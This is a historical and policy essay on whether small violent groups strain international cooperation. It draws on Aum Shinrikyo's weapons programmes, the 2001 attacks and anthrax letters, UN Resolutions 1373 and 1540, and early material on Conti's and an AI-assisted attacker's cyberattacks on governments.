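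Twenty-four states signed the terrorism convention, but only India ratified it, so it never came into force. By then European governments were preparing for another war, and one of them had backed the killers whose crime prompted the treaty. No comparable duties bound every state until the United Nations Security Council imposed them after the September 2001 attacks.

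## Aum Shinrikyo: a rich group that mostly failed

The anarchists had little money and used weapons that almost anyone could get. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had trained scientists, a fortune and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. Its leaders used them to pursue biological and chemical weapons, which had previously been associated with states. If technology had made mass killing easy for private groups by the 1990s, Aum should have been able to do it.

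The fullest account of these programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Between 2008 and 2012 they interviewed leading members, several of whom had been sentenced to death. The members' memories sometimes conflicted, and Seiichi Endo, who had run the biological programme, would not talk. Any explanation of why that programme failed is therefore partly guesswork.

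### Members, money and aims

Chizuo Matsumoto, a nearly blind acupuncturist who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. He had about 1,300 followers by 1987 and 4,000 by the end of 1989. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, puts the number in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Peter Bergen writes in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives an estimate of $1 billion.

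Aum was far too big to count as a small group, but only a few people made and used its weapons. According to Bleek, roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes. About 100 others helped build and run the main chemical plant, many probably without knowing its purpose.

Hideo Murai, who directed the scientific work, had studied physics and worked for a steel company. Endo had done graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University, Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor. Asahara supplied the motive, and educated followers who obeyed him as a saviour supplied the ability, so no one person in Aum needed to have both, a combination Amodei thinks is rare.

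Asahara had predicted the end of the world since 1985. At first he taught that his followers could prevent it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The change followed the parliamentary election of February 1990, in which Asahara and other members ran a campaign that cost about $7 million and Asahara won 1,783 of some 500,000 votes. He concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving and ordered his senior followers to obtain a biological poison.

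### What the programmes achieved

Between March and July 1990 the sect made hundreds of tonnes of liquid that it believed contained botulinum toxin, a bacterial nerve poison. Members released it 20 to 40 times in and around Tokyo, including near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

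In 1992 Endo turned to anthrax. In the summer of 1993 the sect released large quantities of what it had made, again with no known human casualties, although neighbours of one building complained to the police about the smell. The sect had obtained a harmless strain that vets use in vaccines, and Endo apparently failed to make it dangerous. Asahara had begun to lose interest in biological weapons by August 1993, but members made further attempts, the last five days before the subway attack of 1995.

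The sect did better with chemical weapons. Tsuchiya made a small amount of the nerve agent sarin in the summer of 1993, about a month after setting up the equipment. Murai then ordered the production of about 70 tonnes, and the sect built a plant that the United Nations later valued, with its contents, at $30 million. The plant never produced finished sarin, so the sect had to rely on laboratory production. Its first two sarin attacks, both on the leader of a rival religious movement, failed, and the second nearly killed one of the attackers.

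On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges who were about to rule in a case against the sect. The judges survived, but the attack killed eight other people and injured 200. In December, a member murdered a man with VX, another nerve agent. On 20 March 1995, five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains running towards police headquarters.

Thirteen people died in Tokyo by most counts, though Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives 14. The number of injured depends on how injury is defined. Ahmed (2025) writes that more than 5,000 people sought medical care. The usual figure of 6,252 injured consists mainly of people who claimed compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred had severe physical injuries. Some survivors still had problems with memory and coordination more than seven years later.

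On these figures, Aum's chemical weapons killed 22 people, and the plant alone cost more than $1.3 million per death. In 2016 a single gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, as Bergen points out in CTC Sentinel. Aum therefore gives the capability claim only weak support. The sect did make a nerve agent that sent thousands of people to hospital in one morning, but its chemical weapons were less effective than guns at killing people.

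But the death toll could have been much higher. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the sect's plant, and the leaders, who expected a raid, had their stock destroyed. They made the subway sarin in a hurry two months later, and it was only about half as potent as the batch used in Matsumoto. Nakagawa believed that the sect would have achieved mass production within a few years. Such failures may be "less a source of comfort than a warning", according to the study's English summary, which Wittes (2011) reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*.

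According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several American public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack happened in that time, which weakens the most alarming forecasts but is consistent with a small yearly risk.

### Why the biological work failed

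Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Danzig and colleagues think that biological weapons require more of it than chemical ones. Tsuchiya taught himself to make sarin largely from scientific papers. Endo also relied on papers, but he had trained on viruses and was trying to grow bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the study's first edition, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

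Endo also had trouble finding out what he had done wrong. Biological agents take longer to test than chemical ones and may deteriorate in the meantime. When the anthrax attacks failed, Endo blamed the spraying equipment, while others suspected the bacteria. The sect often moved to large-scale production without first confirming that the agent was harmful.

Secrecy made these problems worse. Aum could not advertise for a bacteriologist, so it had to choose one from among trusted believers, and nobody outside that circle could give its leaders a second opinion. The leaders would not order bacteria from a legitimate supplier because the police might trace the purchase. They also preferred to build their own equipment, which broke down repeatedly.

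Inside the circle, rank counted for more than skill. Endo owed his position largely to his religious standing and his success in raising money, so his programme continued despite repeated failures. Tsuchiya was a better scientist but junior, and when he objected in 1994 to a production method he considered inferior, Murai reprimanded him and the sect used the method anyway. Murai also dismissed an engineer's warning that a truck prepared for an attack would catch fire, and the truck did catch fire.

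Fear of discovery disrupted the work several times, even though the police were not looking for weapons. In October 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect expected a raid to follow and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. The complaints about the smell in 1993 forced it to move its anthrax work to the countryside. But the threat of a raid did not make Asahara give up, and in March 1995 it prompted him to attack early. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure can obstruct such a programme even when it does not deter the people running it.

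Bleek describes the biological failure as overdetermined, since several obstacles were each enough to cause it. Even with a dangerous strain, the sect would probably have failed to grow it properly, and even with a successful culture, it would probably have failed to spread it. This makes the failure look less like bad luck. But Bleek also thinks much of the trouble came from Aum's own bungling, which a later group might avoid.

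### Would better tools have made the difference?

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that since the 1980s, analysts have responded to each new technology, from synthetic biology to AI, by wrongly predicting that untrained people would soon be able to make biological weapons. She says they treat information as the main barrier, when building an organisation that can learn is harder.

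Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence comes from a state, the Soviet Union, which designed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory staff could not make it work until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions, and the whole effort took five. Some of the missing knowledge belonged to individuals, but some existed only in the team that had done the work together, and no single member could have written it down. Secret programmes find such knowledge especially hard to acquire because the precautions they take to avoid detection also prevent learning.

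The Islamic State offers some support for this view. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but CTC Sentinel reports that its chemical weapons remained crude. As with Aum, money and recruits were not enough to solve its problems with making weapons.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. This is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work, but it concerns chemistry, which Aum also learned from books. They also cite efforts to document virus production, which are more relevant to biological weapons.

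An AI model might have helped Aum with some of its difficulties. A 2023 Vox article argued that a chatbot could have corrected a basic misunderstanding about the poison the sect was trying to make in 1990. Secrecy also kept Endo from asking anyone for a second opinion, and a chatbot could have given him one without another person learning of the plan. But it could not have made Murai listen, since he ignored accurate advice from his own engineer, and advice alone could not have given Endo hands-on skill. Olvera expects that laboratory robots may eventually replace much of the need for that skill, but only after experts have spent a long time adjusting them to particular tasks.

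Laboratory trials can test how much a model helps a novice. Aum's history is a reason to interpret their results cautiously, because its members had to hide their work, obey a guru and build their own equipment, while trial participants do not. According to the Vox article, however good the tools are, more people may try to make biological weapons if it seems easier, and with enough attempts some may succeed.

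### Why the police did not act earlier

In November 1989 Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. The killers left an Aum badge in the flat, but the police did not visit the sect until 16 days later, when Asahara was abroad, and their investigation failed. After the Matsumoto attack the police focused on one of the victims because he had herbicide at home. By the end of 1994 they had found chemical evidence of sarin production in the soil outside the sect's plant, but no Japanese law banned making poison gas. They planned a raid for 22 March 1995 only after a fingerprint linked a member to a kidnapping.

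The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification* states that the police knew of the subway plot but had no legal way to search for or seize the chemicals. The account by Danzig and colleagues does not support this. It shows that the police had evidence the sect was making sarin, but not that they knew where and when the sect would use it. The planned raid also shows that the police could search the sect's buildings once they had connected the sect to an ordinary crime.

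Japanese police had years of ordinary crimes to investigate. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) traces the sect's murders, kidnappings and burglaries back almost to August 1989, when it gained legal status as a religious body. The gap in the law helps to explain the last few months of inaction, but not the previous five years. Danzig and colleagues also blame fragmented police forces, a lack of concern about terrorism, and the wide freedom that Japan gave to religious bodies. Aum had won its legal status after its members harassed officials and threatened to sue the governor of Tokyo.

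None of these failings arose from a dispute between states. Japan was a rich, orderly democracy that could have stopped the group, not a state sponsor or the kind of fragile country that writers on safe havens usually have in mind. A weak link in a system of global protection may therefore be hard to recognise beforehand, since Japan would not have stood out on an index of failing states.

The Diet, Japan's parliament, responded quickly. In April 1995 it passed a law against making, possessing or releasing sarin and similar poisons, and another to put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect. It tightened the supervision of religious corporations later that year, and in 1999 it allowed the authorities to monitor groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder. Courts sentenced Asahara and 12 followers to death, and Japan executed them in 2018. Most of the harm came from the attacks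 rather than the government's response, which was not true of the Barcelona bombing of 1896.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, also requires each member to pass penal laws that apply these bans to anyone on its territory, including people like Asahara, and to its own citizens abroad. If Japan had already adopted such laws in 1994, the traces of sarin would have been evidence of a crime.

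Negotiators had already considered private offenders before either of Aum's sarin attacks, so the attacks did not prompt this rule. The timeline in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Chemical Weapons Convention marks the 20th year since its historic enactment* shows that negotiations accelerated in 1991, the year of the Gulf War, and that governments signed the treaty in 1993.

The attacks may have sped up ratification. Japan's parliament approved the treaty within a month of the subway attack, as Clinton (1997) recalled in *Statement on the Anniversary of the Sarin Gas Attack in Tokyo, Japan*, and the country completed ratification within six months. The new law against sarin was plainly a response to the attacks, but the link to the treaty is less certain. Japan had signed it two years earlier and would probably have ratified it anyway, so the attack can at most explain the timing.

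There is less evidence of an effect in the United States. President Clinton used the second anniversary of the attack, on 20 March 1997, to urge the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate approved it on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, according to the Stimson Center. But Clinton also warned against being left outside the treaty, which was due to take effect five days after the vote with or without the United States. He could have made that argument if Aum had never existed, and the vote came two years after the attack. Aum gave the treaty's supporters a vivid example, but the order of events doesn't show that it changed the outcome.

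After the treaty took effect, Japan declared Aum's production facilities to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and OPCW (1999) confirmed their destruction. A system that states had designed mainly to monitor one another could thus also deal with a private group's facilities, at least when the government concerned cooperated.

Getting every member to pass the necessary laws has been harder. OPCW guidance allows either criminal or administrative penalties, so governments have some choice in how severely to treat offenders. In 2003, six years after the treaty took effect, its members called for a plan of action for full compliance with Article VII. They had agreed on the rule a decade earlier, and the remaining work was up to national parliaments, prosecutors and police.

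## The attacks of September 2001, the anthrax letters and the Security Council

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, a militant Islamist network, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US Department of Defense. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, lived in Afghanistan under the protection of the Taliban, which ruled most of the country.

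Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the United Nations Security Council, a body of fifteen states whose decisions can bind every UN member, required them all to pass laws against terrorism. Within eighteen months, the Council's members were bitterly divided over an American invasion of Iraq that fear of terrorists had helped to bring about. The claim that empowered small groups make global governance harder has to account for both the cooperation and the division.

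### What the hijackers needed

The hijackers carried small knives and travelled on ordinary tickets. The speed and fuel of the aircraft caused most of the destruction. Jenkins had listed jumbo jets among the fragile targets of industrial societies in 1975, and al-Qaeda found that airliners could also serve as weapons.

The plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, according to *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff study by Roth, Greenburg and Wille for the commission that investigated the attacks. About $300,000 of this passed through the hijackers' accounts at American banks. The hijackers spent it mainly on flying lessons, travel, rent, food and cars, and sent about $26,000 back in the days before the attacks.

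The figure excludes the camps where al-Qaeda chose and trained the men because, according to an appendix to the 9/11 Commission's staff monograph, the camps existed independently of the plot. Al-Qaeda raised about $30 million a year, mostly from donors in the Gulf and from money diverted from Islamic charities. The nineteen hijackers were a small group, but they relied on a larger organisation and on a government that let it operate.

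Even so, the attack supports the capability claim better than Aum Shinrikyo does. Aum's chemical plant alone cost at least sixty times as much as the hijackers' plot, yet the sect killed far fewer people. Al-Qaeda avoided the difficulty of making a weapon by hijacking airliners.

Airlines had trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers, who usually wanted to land and negotiate. The September 2001 attackers exploited this, but the opportunity did not last. Passengers on the fourth aircraft learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back that morning, and airlines later strengthened their cockpit doors. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) consider the jihadist movement too fractured to mount such a sophisticated operation now, though they think AI and drones create threats that are just as dangerous.

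### The cost of the wars

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that the attack had cost the city between $33 billion and $36 billion by June 2002, in lost earnings, destroyed property and clean-up. The wars that followed cost far more.

The best-known estimates of the cost of the post-9/11 wars come from Costs of War, a research project at Brown University. *Reflecting on 25 Years of Forever Wars Post-9/11*, by the project's director, Savell (2026), puts the American cost from late 2001 through 2022 at $8 trillion, including expected future care for veterans. Portside's *The Costs of Post-9/11 Wars Exceed $8 Trillion for U.S* adds that the total includes increased spending on homeland security and counts veterans' care to 2050.

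On these numbers, the United States has spent or committed at least $16 million for every dollar that al-Qaeda put into the plot. In a video released in October 2004, Bin Laden boasted that an operation costing $500,000 had cost America more than $500 billion.

The wars that followed also killed far more people than the attacks. Costs of War's *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026) estimates that violence in the war zones killed 905,000 to 940,000 people up to 2023, about 300 for each person who died on 11 September. At least 408,749 of them were civilians, and the rest included militants, American soldiers and allied forces. The project estimates that another 3.6 to 3.8 million people died indirectly, from causes such as disease and malnutrition. This second figure is much less certain because nobody counted those deaths. The researchers multiplied the direct deaths by four, a ratio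 taken from earlier wars, and acknowledge that the true number is unknown.

Not all of these deaths resulted from American decisions. The totals include deaths in Yemen and in the fight against the Islamic State in Syria, and both countries had civil wars with causes of their own. But even if the response to September 2001 caused only a tenth of the direct deaths, it killed about thirty times as many people as the hijackers did.

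### The anthrax letters

A week after the hijackings, somebody began posting letters full of anthrax spores to American news organisations, and later to two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters contained the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", so they looked like a second attack by al-Qaeda.

The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters on his own. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

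If the FBI was right, Ivins succeeded alone where Aum's whole biological programme had failed. He had a dangerous strain, a proper laboratory and decades of practice, all of which Aum lacked. The government had paid for all three, so he was not an example of a small group acting without a state's resources. His case shows that the ability and the motive Amodei describes can occur in the same person, and that background checks can miss such a person, but it provides little evidence about cheap technology.

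The response to the anthrax letters cost far more than the letters themselves. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days, and a Senate office building stayed closed for three months. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to several billion a year. Some of that money also helped the country prepare for natural epidemics. But it paid for more laboratories and staff to work with dangerous pathogens, which increased the number of people who, like Ivins, had access to them.

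### Why the response can outgrow the attack

A government can respond to an attack with all the resources of the state. The United States could fight for twenty years on borrowed money, which no private group could do. The size of the response therefore depends more on the attacked state's wealth and choices than on the attackers' weapons.

Leaders also have reasons to do too much. In the autumn of 2001 nobody in Washington knew whether more attacks were coming, and the anthrax letters suggested they were. Voters will blame a president who does too little before a second attack. If no second attack comes, it is hard to show that a smaller effort would have been enough.

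An attack can also give officials a chance to pursue an aim they already have, as the Sarajevo murders did for Austria-Hungary. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, pushed to attack Iraq immediately after the hijackings, although Iraq had not carried them out.

Force can then produce new enemies. In *The War on Terrorism*, a Council on Foreign Relations collection for the 25th anniversary of the attacks, Guido Steinberg writes that Germany had only a few dozen jihadist terrorists in 2001 but over a thousand at the peak about ten years later. He attributes this partly to wars in the Muslim world, which have tended to create new groups of recruits. These include the American-led wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, but also Russia's war in Chechnya and the Syrian civil war.

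Some of the response worked. Another contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations collection, Tamir Hayman of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, credits biometric checks at borders and the campaigns against the Islamic State. Olufemi Otubanjo of the Nigerian Institute of International Affairs thinks the new security measures left terrorists less room to operate in Europe and the Americas. So not all of the $8 trillion was wasted, although these gains do not show that invading Iraq was necessary.

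### What Resolution 1373 required

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001, under the chapter of the UN Charter that lets it give binding orders. The resolution required every state to:

- make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, and freeze the assets of people involved in them;
- give no support, active or passive, to people or groups involved in terrorism;
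- deny safe haven to anyone who finances, plans, supports or commits terrorist acts;
- bring such people to justice and treat their acts as serious crimes;
- help other states' criminal investigations, and stop terrorists from crossing borders on forged papers.

The Council also set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee and asked each government to send it a first report within 90 days. All 191 member states had sent one by the middle of 2003.

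The General Assembly adopted a convention against terrorist finance in 1999. It needed 22 ratifications to take effect and had only four by the time of the attacks. Resolution 1373 imposed several of the convention's main duties on all states at once, whether or not they had joined it. These duties were legally binding, unlike the long list of promises from the Rome conference of 1898, which governments could ignore.

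### Following the money

Rules against terrorist finance spread quickly. In October 2001 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that rich countries had founded to fight money laundering, issued special recommendations against it. The task force can publicly list countries that fall short, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business with them. Governments that might have ignored a UN committee therefore had a commercial reason to comply.

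The attacks clearly made this easier. Roth and colleagues describe how earlier American attempts to regulate foreign banks and money-transfer businesses had failed, partly because the banking industry resisted. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had cooperated only selectively, and the US government had more pressing business with the Saudis, such as oil and Iraq. UN economic sanctions on bin Laden had little effect.

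The new rules could not deprive terrorists of all their money. Roth and colleagues considered it "essentially impossible" to cut off al-Qaeda's funds completely. The hijackers' payments looked like those of any foreign students, and the existing controls, which were aimed at drug money and large frauds, could not have picked them out. The cheaper an attack is, the harder it is to block its funding, so here the capability claim lends some support to the governance claim. Tracing payments proved more useful, because it led investigators to terrorists and their supporters. As with the anarchists, the most practical form of cooperation was sharing information between officials.

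Investigators still depended on foreign governments for bank records and often could not get them. The Council's own inspections also reach few countries. According to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026), UN counter-terrorism staff visited seven countries in 2025, including Norway and Somalia. At that rate they would need more than 27 years to visit all 193 member states once.

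### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, helped his country build nuclear weapons. From the 1980s, he and a group of businessmen and engineers also sold centrifuge technology, which enriches uranium, to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They used workshops and trading companies in several countries, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to Italy and found centrifuge parts that a Malaysian factory had made for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him and kept him under house arrest.

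The network's customers were governments rather than terrorists, and Khan had built his career inside a state programme. How much Pakistan's leaders knew remains disputed. The affair exposed a weakest-link problem, because treaties against nuclear weapons mainly bound states, while the network relied on private firms and moved its work to places with weak export laws. Malaysia, for example, did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010.

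In September 2003, shortly before the ship was stopped, President George W. Bush had already asked the UN for a resolution to criminalise such trade. The network's exposure made the need for one harder to deny. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004.

Resolution 1540 requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate laws" against the making, acquiring or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by non-state actors, meaning people and groups not acting under any state's lawful authority (quoted in WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’*, 2022). States must also account for and protect dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports. The resolution was meant to close gaps like Japan's failure to ban the making of sarin before 1995.

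### The complaint that the Council was legislating

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 set general rules for all states, with no end date, whereas earlier Security Council resolutions had usually dealt with a particular conflict or country. At an open debate in April 2004, India, Pakistan and other states objected that the Council was acting as a world legislature. Treaties bind only the states that accept them, but the Council's fifteen members were writing rules for all 191 UN members. Five of the fifteen had nuclear weapons and a permanent veto, and Resolution 1540 placed no new duty on them to disarm.

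Supporters replied that a treaty would take years and that terrorists would not wait. The resolution also left each state to choose its own laws. Pakistan, which then held a temporary seat on the Council, voted in favour despite its objections.

The complaint describes a real drawback of the Council's method. Fifteen governments can agree much faster than 191, but the other 176 then have to carry out rules they did not vote on. Resolution 1540 avoided the wait for ratifications that had kept the League of Nations' 1937 convention from taking effect, but national parliaments and customs officers still had to put it into practice.

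### How far states have carried it out

By late 2025, 185 member states had reported on what they had done or planned to do under Resolution 1540, according to a United Nations briefing to the Council, and eight had never reported. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) adds that 157 states have named an official as a national point of contact. These figures are a better measure of participation than of protection, because a government can file a report and name a contact without searching any shipping containers.

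Evidence about actual laws is less encouraging. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export-control laws. That is considerable progress over a decade, but the other five had not done so 22 years after the resolution. Costa Rica was still drafting its national plan in April 2026, with more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. Council members blamed such gaps on uneven capacity and a shortage of technical help, particularly in developing countries.

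Rivalry between the great powers has also slowed the work. The committee that oversees the resolution should have nine experts but had only six in March 2026, and Council members had not yet agreed on who would chair it. According to Security Council Report, the United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. The United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. The committee is due to complete a full review by December 2027.

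Yet the same rivals keep renewing the arrangement. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council voted unanimously to extend the committee's mandate for ten years (United Nations, 2022). Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) mentions worries that advances in science, technology and commerce were increasing the risk of proliferation. Here, belief in the capability claim helped governments to agree.

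### Iraq

The same belief also helped to divide them. Before September 2001, senior Bush administration officials had worried mainly about hostile states. Afterwards they feared that such a state might give terrorists a weapon of mass destruction. The anthrax letters seemed to show that terrorists already had one. The CIA then learned that bin Laden had met a dismissed Pakistani nuclear scientist, who had shown him a sketch of a bomb, though a sketch is very far from a weapon. Vice President Dick Cheney was worried enough about a chemical or biological attack to travel with a biohazard suit.

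The Bush administration argued that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had weapons of mass destruction and might pass them to al-Qaeda. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final chance to cooperate with inspectors. Early in 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought a further resolution to clear the way for war. France, Russia and Germany opposed it, and the sponsors gave up without a vote. The invasion began on 20 March.

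Iraq had no stockpiles of the chemical weapons that the invasion was meant to keep from terrorists. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members. The war also helped to create al-Qaeda in Iraq, where former Iraqi officials joined with jihadists. The group set off crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007 and later grew into the Islamic State.

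The strongest support that this case offers for the governance claim is that fear of what a few people might do persuaded the most powerful state to act without the Council, as Blum predicts frightened governments will. But fear was not the only cause. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, although the administration would have found it much harder to win support for an invasion without the attacks. Wrong intelligence also led the administration to fear a weapons capability that Saddam did not have.

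The invasion of Iraq also damaged cooperation against terrorism less than one might expect. Resolution 1540 passed thirteen months later, and both the countries that had started the war and those that had opposed it voted for it. The lasting harm was to trust in American leadership. Lydia Khalil of Australia's Lowy Institute argues in the Council on Foreign Relations collection that the response of the United States and its allies weakened America's standing more than the attacks did.

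### A crime without a definition

Resolution 1373 ordered states to punish terrorism without defining it, so each government decides for itself who is a terrorist. UN members have been negotiating a comprehensive convention on terrorism since the 1990s but cannot agree on whether it should cover armed struggles against foreign occupation or the actions of national armies.

This vagueness probably helped the resolution to pass. Russia could apply the resolution to Chechen rebels and China to Uyghur separatists, and other governments had their own enemies in mind. But the vagueness also weakens later cooperation, because police in one country may regard another country's terrorist as a dissident. Timur Söylemez of Turkey's Global Relations Forum, also writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects cooperation to remain piecemeal until states agree on a binding definition of terrorism.

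The United States has recently widened the term further. The Trump administration has designated six Mexican criminal organisations as terrorist groups, although they seek profit rather than political change. In November 2025 it did the same to some organisations it describes as violent and aligned with Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement. An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, calls on other countries to share information about far-left groups. Governments that do not consider these groups terrorists have little reason to help.

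Some governments have used the new powers against their own citizens. Gustavo de Carvalho of the South African Institute of International Affairs gives two examples in the Council on Foreign Relations collection. After attacks in 2014, Kenyan forces rounded up 4,000 people in a Somali district of Nairobi and held them in a stadium, some for weeks, but charged very few. In May 2026 Burkina Faso investigated its students' union for "apology for terrorism" after the union questioned the state's progress in its war on terrorism. Critics of the Rome conference feared similar abuse in 1898 and were mostly wrong, but there is evidence of it now.

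International rules did not necessarily cause this kind of abuse, since Kenya and Burkina Faso could have arrested critics under other laws. But a binding duty to fight an undefined crime gives repressive governments a respectable reason for such arrests. It also makes democracies more reluctant to share names and evidence with those governments.

### Agreement at the anniversary

The Council met again on 11 September 2026, and its members agreed on a statement after reportedly tense talks, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). They had disagreed about which groups to name and what to write about new technology. They named several affiliates of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, including groups in Afghanistan and Africa, the Greek news site Newsbeast reported. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that they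 also expressed concern about terrorists' use of drones and the internet and urged states to cooperate against it.

The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the meeting that condemning terrorism was one of the few things the Council's members still did unanimously, according to The Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists*. The statement was easy to agree on because it created no new duties. Resolution 1373 is better evidence that shared fear can move governments to act, since it obliged them to change their laws and every one of them reported back.

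### Which obstacles mattered

Governments agreed quickly in 2001 partly because al-Qaeda had no powerful state sponsor. Roth and colleagues found no persuasive evidence that any foreign government financed it. Instead, al-Qaeda paid the Taliban about $20 million a year. Only three governments recognised the Taliban, so few had anything to lose by acting against them. In 1914 and 1934, by contrast, the assassins had help from within a state, and cooperation broke down. The 2001 case therefore does not test Jenkins's warning about sponsors, and shared fear may have led governments to cooperate so readily because no major government wanted al-Qaeda to succeed.

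Safe havens proved a lasting obstacle. The Taliban refused to hand over bin Laden, and an American-led force with wide international support drove them from power within months. They returned to power in 2021 after twenty years of war. De Carvalho notes that the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, accounted for under 1% of the world's terrorism deaths in 2007 and now accounts for more than half. Governments there want to defeat the jihadists but lack the means. Otubanjo reports that after national efforts failed, the affected countries set up joint forces, including one shared by Benin, Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Nigeria. The threat made them more willing to cooperate, but another regional force, in the Sahel, achieved little because it was poorly equipped.

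Identifying the attackers was a problem in only one of the two cases. American investigators named the hijackers within days, and the United States could threaten the government that sheltered their leaders, even though it could not deter men who intended to die. The FBI took nearly seven years to attribute the anthrax letters to Ivins. By then the United States had invaded Iraq, partly because the letters had made a biological attack seem imminent, although Iraq had no connection to them.

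## Two cyberattacks on governments: Costa Rica in 2022 and Mexico in 2025–26

Aum's members had to carry sarin onto the trains, and the September 2001 hijackers had to enter the United States and board their aircraft. But a hacker can attack a government on another continent from a laptop. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, add that hackers don't need laboratories or radioactive material, which a government could control. They argue that before AI, the main limit on cyberattacks was the supply of skilled people, because there were always more vulnerable organisations than hackers with time to attack them.

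In April 2022 a criminal gang called Conti shut down much of Costa Rica's government. From December 2025 an unidentified attacker used commercial AI models to break into several Mexican government bodies. Conti employed dozens of people, while the second attacker seems to have had few human helpers or none. The two cases let us compare hacking before and after capable AI agents became available, meaning models that carry out long tasks by running programs and reacting to the results. The comparison is rough because Conti disabled services and demanded money, whereas the second attacker copied data.

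### Inside the Conti gang

Conti used ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and leaves them unusable until the victim pays for a key. It also stole data and threatened to publish it. By March 2022 it had attacked at least 700 victims, mostly large companies, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022). In 2021 it attacked Ireland's health service, which took four months to restore its systems, at an estimated cost of more than $600 million.

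When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Conti declared its support for Russia. A Ukrainian security researcher responded by publishing almost two years of the gang's internal messages, which resembled those of a badly run software company. According to Krebs on Security (2022), Conti had departments for programmers, testers, administrators and hackers, and a human resources department that was always recruiting. Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, and many complained about working for days without a break. The gang repeatedly lost control of computers it had infected, in one case probably because somebody had forgotten to renew an internet domain.

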